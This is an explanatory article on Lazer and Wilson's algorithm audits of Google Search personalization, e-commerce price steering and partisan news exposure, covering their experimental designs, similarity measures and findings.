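# David Lazer and Christo Wilson's work on auditing algorithms

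## The two researchers and what an algorithm audit is

David Lazer and Christo Wilson are professors at Northeastern University in Boston who study how search engines, online shops and other websites treat different users. Lazer is a political scientist and Wilson a computer scientist. Since 2013 they have published a series of algorithm audits together, most of them on Google Search. Alan Mislove, another Northeastern computer scientist, was the third senior author on the early papers. An algorithm audit tests an automated system by examining its inputs and outputs, usually without access to its code. The researchers send the system queries, record what comes back, and work out which facts about a user changed the answer.

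### Two careers

Lazer taught at the Harvard Kennedy School from 1998 to 2009 and then moved to Northeastern. WGBH's biographical page *David Lazer* lists him as lead author of a 2009 article in *Science* on computational social science, the study of human behaviour through large digital records. He also led a 2014 critique of Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza from people's searches.

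Wilson came from computer security. His curriculum vitae lists his 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as *Battling Spam and Sybils on the Social Web*. Sybils are multiple fake accounts run by one operator. The thesis was good preparation for auditing, since many audits depend on fake accounts that a website treats as real. Wilson joined Northeastern in 2012.

Northeastern University's news service dates the search work to 2013, but the first paper appeared at the World Wide Web Conference that year, so the work must have started somewhat earlier, probably soon after Wilson arrived. Anikó Hannák, then a doctoral student, was the first of the paper's seven authors, and Lazer, Mislove and Wilson were the last three. In 2014 the three professors won a $727,000 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research,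 with Wilson as principal investigator.

The evidence on who contributed what is indirect. In the summary of that grant, Northeastern University's *Towards Transparency of Personalization on the Web*, the applicants wrote that computer scientists regard personalization as simply a tool for ranking information, while political scientists and sociologists fear inadvertent censorship and "echo chambers", and economists fear that shops will use it to raise prices for some customers. The summary and the researchers' training suggest that Lazer mainly brought the political question and that Wilson and Mislove mainly brought the means of measuring, though the division was probably not strict. Lazer holds a joint appointment in computer science, and Wilson had already co-written a paper on social relationships for a communication conference before he encountered the Northeastern group's questions.

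### The filter bubble

Eli Pariser raised the worry that prompted the first paper in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Pariser, board president of the campaign group MoveOn.org, argued that Google no longer gave everyone the most broadly popular results but tried to predict what each person would click on. He feared this would create a filter bubble, in which an algorithm shows people mostly what fits their existing views. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he dated the filter bubble's arrival at Google to December 4, 2009, when the company announced personalized search for everyone, using cookies to follow individuals' behaviour across the web.

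In one of Pariser's examples, from the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got links to travel agencies. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the 2013 paper, repeats the example, but its account of how search engines work shows that this is weak evidence of personalization. Two people may see different pages for reasons unrelated to who they are. Google may have updated its index between the two searches, their queries may have reached data centres holding slightly different copies of the index, or one of them may have been included in a trial of a new ranking.

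Outsiders had no good way to tell these explanations apart. Search engines did not label personalized results. In a 2011 blog post, Google had listed the information it used to personalize results (language, location, past searches and contacts on its Google+ social network) but had not explained how it used it. The large academic literature on personalized search was mostly about building better personalization, and few studies had tried to measure what the big companies were already doing. Anyone checking Pariser's claim needed personal data from many real users and a baseline showing what a person would have seen without personalization. Hannák and colleagues took seriously the possibility that personalized and ordinary results barely differed, in which case the fear of a bubble was misplaced.

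### From landlords to search engines

Social scientists had already faced a similar problem: landlords and employers who discriminate don't usually announce it, and a single rejected applicant can rarely show why they were rejected. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the standard solution, the audit study, to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers present applicants who differ in only one characteristic. To study employment, for example, they write résumés with equal education and experience, put the name "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and send them at random to real employers. If the Emilys get more replies, the name is the likely cause.

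Some audits instead send actors to test how people behave face to face. Their results are weaker evidence, because any two actors differ in more than race or sex. This is less of a problem with website accounts, since a programmer can make two of them nearly identical.

A search for "pizza" shows how the idea carries over. Researchers set up two browsers with the same settings, give one an internet address in Boston and the other an address in New York, and run the search on both at the same moment. The pages differ, but some of the difference may be chance. To measure how much, they run a third browser at the same moment, configured exactly like the Boston one, as a control. Suppose the two Boston pages disagree on one link in ten, while the New York page differs from them on six. One link in ten is then the noise floor, the rate at which identical browsers disagree, and the researchers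 can attribute only the excess to location. Personalization here means a difference in results caused by something about the user, such as location, login or history.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run fake accounts or scripted browsers that differ in one chosen feature. A real-user audit collects, with consent, the results that actual people receive. Sock puppets are better for isolating a cause, but a browser with an invented history may look nothing like one a person has used for ten years of searches. Only a real-user audit can show what people actually see.

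Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five designs, and were frank about the drawbacks of each:

- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. There is a precedent in the airline industry. American Airlines had programmed its reservation system to favour its own flights, and in 1984 US regulators ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Internet companies guard their code as a trade secret, however, and publishing it would help spammers. Even expert programmers given part of the ranking code of the discussion site Reddit disagreed in public about what it did.
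- A noninvasive user audit asks people what they saw online, or asks them to share their searches and results. It leaves the platform undisturbed, but without an experiment it is hard to say what caused a difference, and people's memories are poor. Sandvig and colleagues suggested that browser plug-ins could record the pages instead.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends a site repeated requests and stores the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. Again there is no experimental manipulation, and the site's terms of service may forbid it.
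- The sock-puppet design gives researchers the most control. It also requires them to deceive the platform and feed it false data, which in 2014 carried a real legal risk under the US anti-hacking statute, a risk later contested in court.
- A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid people who run searches on request. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, since hiring a person to use a website is much less likely to break the law than writing a program to imitate one.

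They also saw that the analogy with housing was imperfect. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, and no single landlord matters much. An audit of search is in practice an audit of Google, which handled as much as 98% of searches in some countries. Such an audit is therefore closer to investigative reporting than to a survey, and Google has lawyers who could challenge it.

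The Northeastern researchers had combined two of these designs a year before the typology appeared. They paid 200 Google users to run a fixed list of searches, and they created accounts to test which features of a user changed the results. They called this measuring personalization. Northeastern University's *Assessing the Impact of Online Personalization on Algorithmic Culture* still refers to a "Personalization Research group" of Lazer, Mislove and Wilson, but the group's homepage is now titled *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*. Sandvig worked at the University of Michigan and his co-authors at the University of Illinois, so the typology came from outside the partnership.

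### Why test from outside?

Companies have the code and all the data, so they may seem best placed to study their own algorithms. Lazer took up this point in *The Rise of the Social Algorithm* (2015), a commentary for *Science* written to accompany a study by Facebook's own researchers. He used "social algorithm" to mean a program that assesses people, estimates what they want and gives them a customized experience. The Facebook team examined about 10 million American users and found that the news feed filtered out some opposing political views, though less than people's own choices about friends and reading did.

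Lazer praised the study and thought the result important, but he had separate reasons for wanting outside research. He argued that even an insider would learn little from reading the code, because the patterns that matter emerge from the interplay of the algorithm with its users' behaviour. Somebody therefore has to observe the system in use. An effect that is small today can also grow when the company changes the algorithm, as Facebook had done three times since the analysis. The company had just cut back the data that outside researchers could collect through its applications, and Lazer saw a risk that "the only people who can study Facebook are researchers at Facebook".

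Outside audits have limits. No university team in 2015 could have assembled 10 million users, and Hannák and colleagues conceded that their own findings might hold only for a short time. The advantage of outside researchers is that they are free to choose the question and publish the answer. Lazer was less alarmed than Pariser. He noted that friends and newspapers had always filtered what people learned, and he wanted to know how the new filters differed.

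Four years later Lazer and Mislove, but not Wilson, were among 23 researchers who made the case more broadly in a review in *Nature*. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed that scientists study artificial intelligence systems as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in their surroundings. It pointed out that in many settings outsiders can observe only a commercial system's inputs and outputs, and that even the source code may not be enough to predict what the system will do. It also objected that the people studying these systems were mostly the people who had built them, who seldom have training in experiments on behaviour. Its sample questions included whether news-ranking algorithms create filter bubbles and whether pricing algorithms discriminate, both of which the Northeastern group had been working on for years. Iyad Rahwan of MIT led the paper,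 and it is not a statement of Lazer's views in particular.

Access to data has since become a larger part of Lazer's argument. He co-wrote an October 2022 manifesto for a coalition to defend independent research on technology, according to Tech Policy Press's *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition* (2024). He also leads the National Internet Observatory with Wilson and their colleague David Choffnes, an NSF-funded project that gathers browsing data from volunteers. A speaker presenting the project complained that researchers "study the 'attention economy' while rarely measuring attention". Most people post little or nothing, so a study of posts misses most of what people do online.

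Wilson's stated reasons have more to do with harm and accountability. In the summary of a grant he held alone from 2016, Northeastern University's *Towards Methodologies and Tools for Conducting Algorithm Audits*, he defined an algorithm audit as the use of controlled experiments to find out how a system functions and whether it may cause harm. Strictly applied, this definition would exclude his later studies with Lazer that only recorded what people saw. In a 2023 lecture he described an "information asymmetry": companies know a great deal about the public, which knows little about how they use that information. Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor explores the harms linked to algorithmic systems* (2023) quotes him saying "You can't contest or challenge what you cannot understand" and comparing the auditor to a journalist who investigates a politician.

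### Which audits are whose

Lazer and Wilson wrote only some of the group's papers together. They co-wrote the 2013 search study, a 2014 study of prices on shopping and travel sites, and several later audits of political searches and of Google's autocomplete suggestions. Le Chen, Mislove and Wilson wrote the well-known audits of Uber's surge pricing (2015) and of pricing by sellers on Amazon Marketplace (2016) without Lazer. Wilson also published studies of racial and gender bias on the freelance sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr (2017) and of gender in résumé search engines (2018) without Lazer.

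The records conflict on whether Lazer co-wrote a 2015 paper on how location affects search results. Wilson's curriculum vitae doesn't list him as an author, but the publication list on Lazer's Northeastern University faculty page does. The faculty page is probably right, since people more often omit a name than invent one. A university report of Wilson's 2023 lecture credits him alone with discovering that travel sites sometimes give more expensive fares more prominence, which was the subject of the 2014 paper he wrote with Lazer, Mislove, Hannák and Gary Soeller.

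## Separating personalization from noise in search and shopping audits

The 2013 study of Google was the model for later audits of location and prices. Its basic experiment was the pizza test on a larger scale, and the researchers spent most of their effort ruling out causes other than personalization for differences between two pages.

### The procedure

Hannák and colleagues collected their data in the fall of 2012. For each feature they wanted to test, they created one Google account per value of the feature, plus a duplicate as a control. The gender test, for instance, used four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account as the control. The accounts in a test were otherwise identical, and by default each belonged to a 27-year-old woman using Chrome on Windows 7. To keep Google from spotting the accounts as fakes, the researchers set them up by hand, gave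 each one a name and a picture, and read the welcome emails.

A scripted browser logged in to each account and ran the same 120 queries. Most came from Google's published list of the most popular searches of 2011, and ten health queries came from the medical site WebMD. The full set also covered gadgets, clothing brands, travel, books and news, and ten queries were political, such as "Obama Jobs Plan". The script saved the first page of results for each query and repeated the list daily for a week.

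The researchers sent each query from every account at the same time, so that updates to Google's index could not make the results differ, and they directed all their traffic to a single Google address to avoid differences between data centres. Because Google guesses a user's location from the computer's IP address, they sent the queries from a block of neighbouring addresses, except when they were testing location.

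A search can also affect the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google listed shops in Hawaii alongside the one in Boston. They called this the carry-over effect and measured how long it lasted. One browser searched for "test", paused, and then searched for "touring", while another searched only for "touring". When the pause was shorter than ten minutes, the two browsers shared only about seven in ten results, because the first got pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. The scripts therefore waited 11 minutes between queries, so a list of 120 took most of a day.

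The researchers used the duplicate control to account for Google's trials of new rankings, which the other measures did not address, and for any sources of noise they had not anticipated.

The researchers sent some queries through 22 machines rented from an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Nine of the machines received pages with British links, probably because Google had assigned their IP addresses to the wrong country. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for personalization, but it had nothing to do with the accounts, and the researchers stopped using those machines.

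### Comparing two pages

Hannák and colleagues used two measures to compare two pages. Suppose a test account receives a.com, b.com and c.com, in that order, and the control receives c.com, then b.com.

The Jaccard index is the number of links that appear on both pages divided by the number of distinct links across the two pages. Here that is 2/3, or 0.67. An index of 1 means that the pages have the same links, though possibly in a different order, and 0 means that they share none.

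Edit distance detects changes in order. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of adjacent items that turns one list into the other. In the example it is 2, one for deleting a.com and one for swapping the remaining links.

Both measures ignore content. Two reports of the same speech on different news sites count as different results, even if a reader would learn the same thing from either. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and left it for later work.

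### What 200 hired users saw

To measure how much Google personalized real people's search results, the researchers paid 200 Google users $2 each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The users sent their web traffic through the researchers' relay server, or proxy, and opened a page that ran 80 searches automatically. Whenever a search passed through the proxy, two scripts logged in to nearly unused Google accounts and ran the same search at the same moment. Each search therefore produced three pages of results, one from the user and two from controls.

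The users' results differed from a control's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two controls' results differed from each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers compare 1,000 positions on results pages. The two controls have different links at 150 of them, so the noise floor is 15%. A user and a control have different links at 267, or 26.7%. Subtracting the noise leaves 117 positions, or 11.7%, as the estimate of personalization. The method gives only a rate, so it can't identify which of the 267 differences come from personalization.

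Hannák and colleagues called the figure a lower bound. Google's encrypted search page rejected traffic from proxies, so the users' searches went to the unencrypted page, while the controls used the encrypted one. The unencrypted page carried a notice that some kinds of personalization were unavailable there.

This difference could also raise the figure, if the two versions of Google gave everyone slightly different results. In the 2017 version of the paper, Hannák and colleagues reported a check with three clean browsers. Two browsers on the encrypted page received almost exactly the same links, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998, but the index fell to 0.95 between an encrypted and an unencrypted browser. They concluded that encryption mattered less than ordinary noise. By their own numbers, that holds for the order of the links but not for which links appeared. Some of the 11.7 points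 may therefore come from the encryption, so "lower bound" is probably a little too strong.

Many of the most personalized queries were names of shops, such as "gap" and "home depot", though "greece" and "human rights" were too. Results for factual questions like "what is gout" hardly varied. The researchers read through the most personalized pages and found that most of the differences came from location, as users were getting different branches of the same store. All the searches had reached Google from the proxy's address, so Google must have known where these users lived in some other way, presumably from their accounts or cookies.

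The 2017 version adds 100 users of Microsoft's search engine Bing, for whom the figure was 15.8 points. Several of the most personalized queries on Bing were political, including "tax cuts" and "abortion". Hannák and colleagues conclude in one passage that Bing personalized more than Google, but elsewhere they warn against comparing engines that may cover topics differently. The encryption problem is another reason for caution, since it affected only Google.

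### Which features mattered

The researchers used fake accounts to test what caused the differences and found that only logging in and location measurably changed Google's results. Logging in didn't change which links appeared, but it changed their order by about two places on average compared with a browser that discarded its cookies. Location changed both the links and their order. Accounts searching from ten different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 against the Massachusetts control and an edit distance of 2.12. Hannák and colleagues describe the Jaccard index of 0.91 as a difference of about one result per page. However, replacing one link on a page of ten gives an index of 9/11, or 0.82, so 0.91 is closer to one replaced link every two pages.

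The gender and age on an account made no difference, and neither did the browser or operating system. To test histories, the researchers took data from Quantcast, a firm that estimates which kinds of people visit which websites, and made 20 accounts behave like members of different groups, such as people earning more than $150,000 a year. In one experiment, the accounts ran 100 searches a day that suited their group before starting the standard list. In another they also clicked on matching results, and in a third they browsed 50 suitable websites. The accounts' results did not diverge from those of accounts with no history.

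Perhaps these histories were too mixed for a search engine to learn from. For the 2017 version, Hannák and colleagues therefore ran a much cruder test, which was also the paper's most direct test of the filter bubble. They assigned each of ten accounts a news site, such as Fox News. Each account ran 24 news searches a day for 30 days and clicked on its assigned site whenever it appeared in the top ten. By the end, on both Google and Bing, the assigned sites ranked no higher for these accounts than for an account that never clicked on anything.

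The tests with fake accounts do not fully explain what the hired users saw. The two features that mattered in those tests, login status and address, cannot account for the 11.7 points, because the hired users and their controls were all logged in and all appeared to be at the same address. The real accounts must have contained something the fake ones lacked. Stored locations could well explain much of the difference, and years of accumulated searches may explain some of the rest.

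According to Schwartz, in *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*, Google later told CNBC that it personalized rankings only by location and by the immediate context of a prior search. The second factor is the carry-over effect. Google had an interest in playing personalization down, but its statement agrees with the negative result from the fake accounts.

### Does distance change political results?

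A search engine that uses location could sort people politically even if it ignores politics, because where people live is related to their income, race and party. In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues looked for this effect in Ohio, a closely fought state. They chose 59 points: the centres of 22 states, of 22 Ohio counties, and of 15 voting districts about a mile apart in Cuyahoga County. (The paper also gives totals of 66 and 75, but the three groups add up to 59.) Their scripts imitated an iPhone and sent false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google. As a check, they gave 50 machines around the country the same false position, and 94% of the results were identical.

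They ran 240 queries, made up of 33 local ones such as "bank" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics and the names of 120 politicians. They ran each query twice from each location, so every location had its own control.

For local queries, between 18% and 34% of the results varied with location, and six to ten links changed order after the researchers subtracted the noise. The differences grew with distance, especially between the county and state scales. Results for politicians and controversial topics stayed so close to the noise floor that Kliman-Silver and colleagues hesitated to call the remaining differences personalization. The exceptions included politicians with common names, such as "Bill Johnson", for whom Google may have returned results about other people with the same name.

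Local queries were also by far the noisiest. Two identical browsers at the same location often received substantially different pages. About a quarter of this noise came from Google Maps results, often because they appeared on only one of the two pages. An auditor who compared single searches from two towns would have wrongly attributed this noise to the distance between them.

This seems to contradict the 2013 paper, which ranked politics as the most personalized category of query. But that ranking pooled all the experiments, including those in which the tested feature had no effect, and political results were also among the quickest to change from day to day. Some of the apparent personalization was therefore probably noise. The 2015 study provides better evidence because it had a control for every query at every point.

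Kliman-Silver and colleagues also compared the voting districts on 25 demographic measures, including poverty, education and ethnic make-up. None explained why some districts received similar results. However, fifteen districts in one county are a small sample, so the study could easily have missed a weak effect.

### Prices

Online shops have a clearer motive than search engines to treat customers differently. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues applied the method from the Google audit to ten retailers and six travel sites. They looked for price discrimination, in which two users see different prices for the same item, and price steering, in which two users see different products, or the same products in a different order, so that one of them sees the more expensive items first.

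Price discrimination is easy to detect once a script has read the prices. Detecting steering requires a measure of how far expensive items have moved toward the top of the page, so the researchers used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which comes from research on search engines. They added up the prices on a page, giving less weight to items lower down. The first price counts in full, and the price in each later position *i* is divided by log₂(*i*). They then divided this sum by the sum for the same products sorted from most to least expensive.

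Suppose a page lists three hotels at $300, $100 and $200, in that order. The first two prices count in full, because log₂(2) is 1, and the third is divided by log₂(3), or about 1.585. The total is 300 + 100 + 126 = 526. In descending order of price, the total would be 300 + 200 + 63 = 563, so the page's nDCG is 526/563, or about 0.93. With the cheapest first, the total is 489 and the score is about 0.87. Because even this order scores well above zero, modest differences in nDCG can matter. In the study, the ideal list combined all the products that the user and both controls had received, so a page could also score low because it offered cheaper products.

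The researchers hired 300 people, 100 each for general shopping, hotels and rental cars, and again matched every search with two controls. They found personalization on nine of the 16 sites, according to the abstract. The introduction gives the number as eight, but the body of the paper reports personalization on four retailers and five travel sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Where prices differed, the hired users saw higher ones than the controls on average, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One user saw a hotel room at $633 while both controls saw it at $565.

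Fake accounts then identified triggers on seven sites:

| Site | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logging in as a member | Different prices on about 5% of hotels, $12 lower on average |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | Random test group, tied to a cookie | Different hotels, with dearer ones first in some groups |
| Priceline | Clicking on or reserving cheap rooms | A very different order, unrelated to price |
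| Travelocity | Safari on an Apple mobile device | Prices about $15 lower on about 5% of hotels |
| Home Depot | Mobile browser | Mostly different and dearer products |

The Priceline test required real reservations. Every night for a week, the researchers booked pay-on-arrival rooms, using one account for the cheapest and another for the most expensive, and they cancelled all the reservations at the end.

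Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* reported that Home Depot's average product price was $120 on desktop computers and $230 on smartphones. Home Depot may not have intended this difference, since its phone and computer websites were built differently. Hannak and colleagues still counted it as personalization because the user's browser triggered it. Android users also saw prices change by an average of 41 cents on about 6% of products.

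The researchers discovered Expedia's test groups because their control failed. The control's results never matched its twin's, while browsers with nothing in common got identical results. The researchers suspected that Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to groups and using a cookie to remember each visitor's group. If so, a browser that deleted its cookies after every request would move between groups. When they tested this, 62% of the browser's pages matched the first group, 21% the second and 9% the third. The first two groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of their results.

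Whether random trials on users count as personalization depends on the definition. The researchers treated such trials as noise in the Google study, but in the shopping study they counted any difference that depended on information from the user's browser, including cookies, so Expedia qualified. However, Expedia had apparently chosen these customers at random rather than by estimating what each would pay.

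Before publication, the researchers wrote to the six companies behind these sites, and two replied. Orbitz confirmed the members' discounts but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", which the researchers then removed. Expedia confirmed its tests but denied discriminating on the price of rental cars. Northeastern University reports on its project page that the researchers rechecked their data and again found that real users saw altered car prices significantly more often than the controls did. The university invites doubters to download the data, but it has published only the data from the fake accounts, none of which triggered any personalization of rental cars. It withholds the hired users' data for privacy reasons, so an outsider cannot settle the dispute from the published files.

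### How much a null result proves

A difference well above the noise floor is good evidence of personalization, but finding no such difference is much weaker evidence that personalization is absent. The researchers acknowledge in both the search and the shopping papers that they could draw conclusions only about the features and queries they had tried. In the shopping study, for example, hired users received personalized results from Sears and Newegg that no fake account reproduced. The higher prices on travel sites are also unexplained, since the triggers that the researchers found there either lowered prices or left them unchanged.

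The most likely weakness is thin histories, a general drawback of sock puppets. Even a month of scripted clicking on Fox News leaves out purchases, emails and travel. The negative results on history are therefore evidence against a filter bubble that forms within weeks from clicks alone, but weaker evidence against slower effects.

The findings also become outdated. Expedia reshuffled its groups during the study, and Google has changed far more since 2012. According to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, signed-in users who leave the setting on can now get results and AI answers based on their past activity, age, gender and home address, though Google says it personalizes only some results. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Google began letting users connect their Google Wallet to AI Mode, its conversational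 form of search, in November 2026, with Google Drive and the Gemini app to follow.

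## Audits that record what real users see

The fake accounts in the 2013 study explained only part of the hired users' results, so the Northeastern group needed to observe the results Google returned to real browsers with years of cookies and search history. The relay server the group had used in 2012 did not work with Google's encrypted search page.

A browser extension, a small program added to a browser such as Chrome, avoids the problem because it reads a page after the browser has decrypted it. It can also run its own searches using the person's logins and cookies. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) used an extension in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. Ronald Robertson was then a doctoral student at Northeastern.

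Researchers can use an extension to run a fixed list of queries in every participant's browser or to record the searches people make for themselves. With a fixed list, they can pair each page with a control, but they don't learn what people search for. Recording people's own searches captures real behaviour but provides no control, since hardly any two people type the same words at the same moment. The group ran a fixed list in 2017 and recorded people's own searches in 2018 and 2020.

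Either way, researchers have to recruit people, so they collect far less data than scripts can. For *Searching for Elected Officials* (2025), Wan, Guo and colleagues, including Lazer and Robertson, used scripts to run daily searches for members of Congress from all 435 districts and collected 20.1 million results pages in the last four months of 2020. The 2020 audit of real users collected about 226,000.

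### The inauguration searches

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson collected their data around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They recruited 187 people from the online subject pools Prolific and CrowdFlower, in groups of 14 to 46 on six dates over about a month. The participants answered a survey about their politics and their opinion of Trump and then installed the extension.

The extension opened an ordinary window and an incognito window, a private mode in which Chrome withholds the user's existing cookies. It ran each query in both windows at once and saved the two pages. It searched for 21 "root" queries, such as "Donald Trump", "republican" and "China", and for the four suggestions that Google's autocomplete offered for each root, which made 105 queries. The suggestions, and therefore the queries, differed between people. "China" produced 69 different suggestions across the sample,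 while "2017 US President" produced the same four for everyone. The researchers collected pairs of pages for 15,337 queries.

A difference between the two windows mainly reflects cookies, which Google uses to identify the logged-in user and their past activity. Location contributes little because both windows use the same IP address, although a signed-in account may also hold a stored address. The extension did not open a second incognito window to measure ordinary noise, so the scores include that noise and overstate personalization. This affects comparisons between groups of users less, provided the noise is equal across groups.

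The earlier audits used measures that give similar weight to changes at the top and bottom of a page, even though people click mostly on the first few results. Robertson and colleagues switched to rank-biased overlap. It takes the share of links that two pages have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor *p* at each step. They set *p* at 0.938 to match the weights to data on where people click, and defined personalization as one minus the overlap. On this scale, swapping the first two links on a page adds about 0.06 to the score, while swapping the ninth and tenth adds only 0.004.

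Personalization was fairly low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to a Google account, which agrees with the 2013 study, and it did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People with a mild opinion of Trump, for or against, received more personalization than people with a strong one, for no obvious reason. This last result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The statistical tests counted each pair of pages as a separate observation even though each participant supplied about 80, so small differences look more certain than they are.

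Personalization was also 37.6% higher on January 20 than on February 17. The researchers describe January 20 as the day after the inauguration, but it was inauguration day. The cause of the difference is unclear because breaking news could have increased either real personalization or just the noise, and the researchers recruited different people each week.

Robertson and colleagues also examined the make-up of the results page and identified 14 types of result, including maps, videos and embedded tweets. Boxes in which Google answers a question directly took 35% of the top positions, and rows of news cards took another 30%. An audit limited to ordinary blue links would have missed most of what people saw first. The researchers could not extract a source link from about two-thirds of the answer boxes, which makes it hard for readers and auditors to judge where the information came from.

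### Scoring a page's partisan lean

Because a personalization score doesn't measure political slant, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) developed a partisan audience score for websites in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, a second paper on the same 187 people. They used a large panel of Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to US voter registration records. The score compares the fraction of the panel's Republicans who shared links to a site with the fraction of its Democrats who did. It is in effect the difference between the two fractions divided by their sum. If 2% of the Republicans and 6% of the Democrats shared a site, its score is (2 − 6)/(2 + 6), or −0.5. Scores range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to 1 for a site that only Republicans shared. Robertson and colleagues published the scores for other researchers to use, leaving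 out sites with fewer than 50 shares.

A site scores zero when equal fractions of the two parties shared it. That doesn't make the site neutral, because the score is based on who shares a site rather than what it publishes, and people sometimes share articles to denounce them. Mainstream national newspapers tend to score slightly below zero (*The New York Times* scores −0.26 and *The Washington Post* −0.23), so a page full of them gets a negative score even if the search engine's ranking has no political bias. The scores are more useful for comparing two pages, or two groups of users, than for judging a single page against zero.

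To score a whole page, the researchers gave more weight to the links near the top. They took the average score of the first link, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on down the page, and averaged those averages. Suppose a page lists Fox News (0.61), *The New York Times* (−0.26) and *The Washington Post* (−0.23), in that order:

- The first link alone averages 0.61.
- The first two average (0.61 − 0.26)/2 = 0.175.
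- All three average (0.61 − 0.26 − 0.23)/3 = 0.04.

The rank-weighted average is (0.61 + 0.175 + 0.04)/3, or 0.275, while the plain average is 0.04. If Fox News moves to the bottom, the plain average stays at 0.04 but the rank-weighted average falls to −0.155.

Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a filter bubble. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so the average page scored further right when results were weighted by rank than when they were unweighted. This does not show that Google favours the right, because the top of a page often holds an official site or a politician's own Twitter account, which may have different audiences from the newspapers below them. The lean also varied with the query and the type of result.

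The study found no evidence of filter bubbles, but only 22% of its participants, about 40 people, had a positive opinion of Trump. It could therefore have missed a modest difference in how Google treated his supporters.

### Recording people's own searches

In both 2018 papers, the researchers chose the starting queries. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine argued in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections* for putting voters at the centre of such audits. In its next study, the Northeastern group let people search as they normally would. Robertson, Green and colleagues released the preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, in 2022, and *Nature* published the study in 2023.

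The researchers surveyed people around the US elections of 2018 and 2020 and paid those who agreed to install an extension. They distinguished three measures:

- Exposure is what a search page showed the user. The extension saved a copy of the first page of results for each Google search.
- Follows are the results that the user then opened. In 2018 the researchers took these from the click log in each person's Google account. Google later changed the log, so in 2020 the extension tracked which browser tab was active and counted pages opened within a minute of the search.
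- Engagement is everything the user visited on the web, according to the browser's own history.

Suppose someone searches for "border wall", opens the third result, and then visits Fox News from a bookmark. All the links on the results page count as exposure, the third result counts as a follow, and both visits count as engagement.

The published study's exposure data cover 102,114 results pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023). The preprint's counts are slightly different, and its engagement data cover more people, 333 in the first wave and 688 in the second.

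The table shows the preprint's main results. The partisan gap is the average audience score of the news that strong Republicans saw or visited, minus the same average for strong Democrats.

| Measure | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Follows | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
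| Engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

In both years the gap was smallest in what Google showed people and largest in what they visited overall. All the gaps are modest on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest, 0.206, is about the distance between *Salon* and *Jacobin*, both on the left, and less than a quarter of the distance between *The New York Times* and Fox News. Robertson and colleagues took the pattern to mean that there were no filter bubbles on Google, but that people's own choices created "at least some degree of online echo chambers".

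The researchers classified news as unreliable by combining ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists review news sites, with an earlier academic list. In both waves, strong Republicans visited significantly more unreliable news than independents, but after adjusting for demographics and queries, the researchers found that Google had not shown strong Republicans significantly more of it. Most participants rarely visited such sites; in each wave, about 12% accounted for 90% of the visits.

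The percentages for unreliable news are harder to compare than the partisan gaps. The exposure figure is the share of results pages with at least one unreliable site, while the follows and engagement figures presumably count individual visits to news sites. Even at face value, the percentages don't rise steadily from exposure to follows to engagement in 2020, when engagement was slightly below follows.

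### Do users' choices outweigh the algorithm?

The election study had no control pages, so it could not measure personalization directly. The exposure gap combines the effects of personalization, location and the words people typed. Because the whole gap was only 0.037 to 0.062, personalization cannot have contributed much partisan sorting unless the other influences offset it.

In an early version of the preprint, the researchers described the gap as "a weak filter bubble effect", as Hendrix (2022) noted in *'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*. In the revised version, they attributed most of the gap to demographics and to queries, which they had summarized statistically based on which words tended to occur together.

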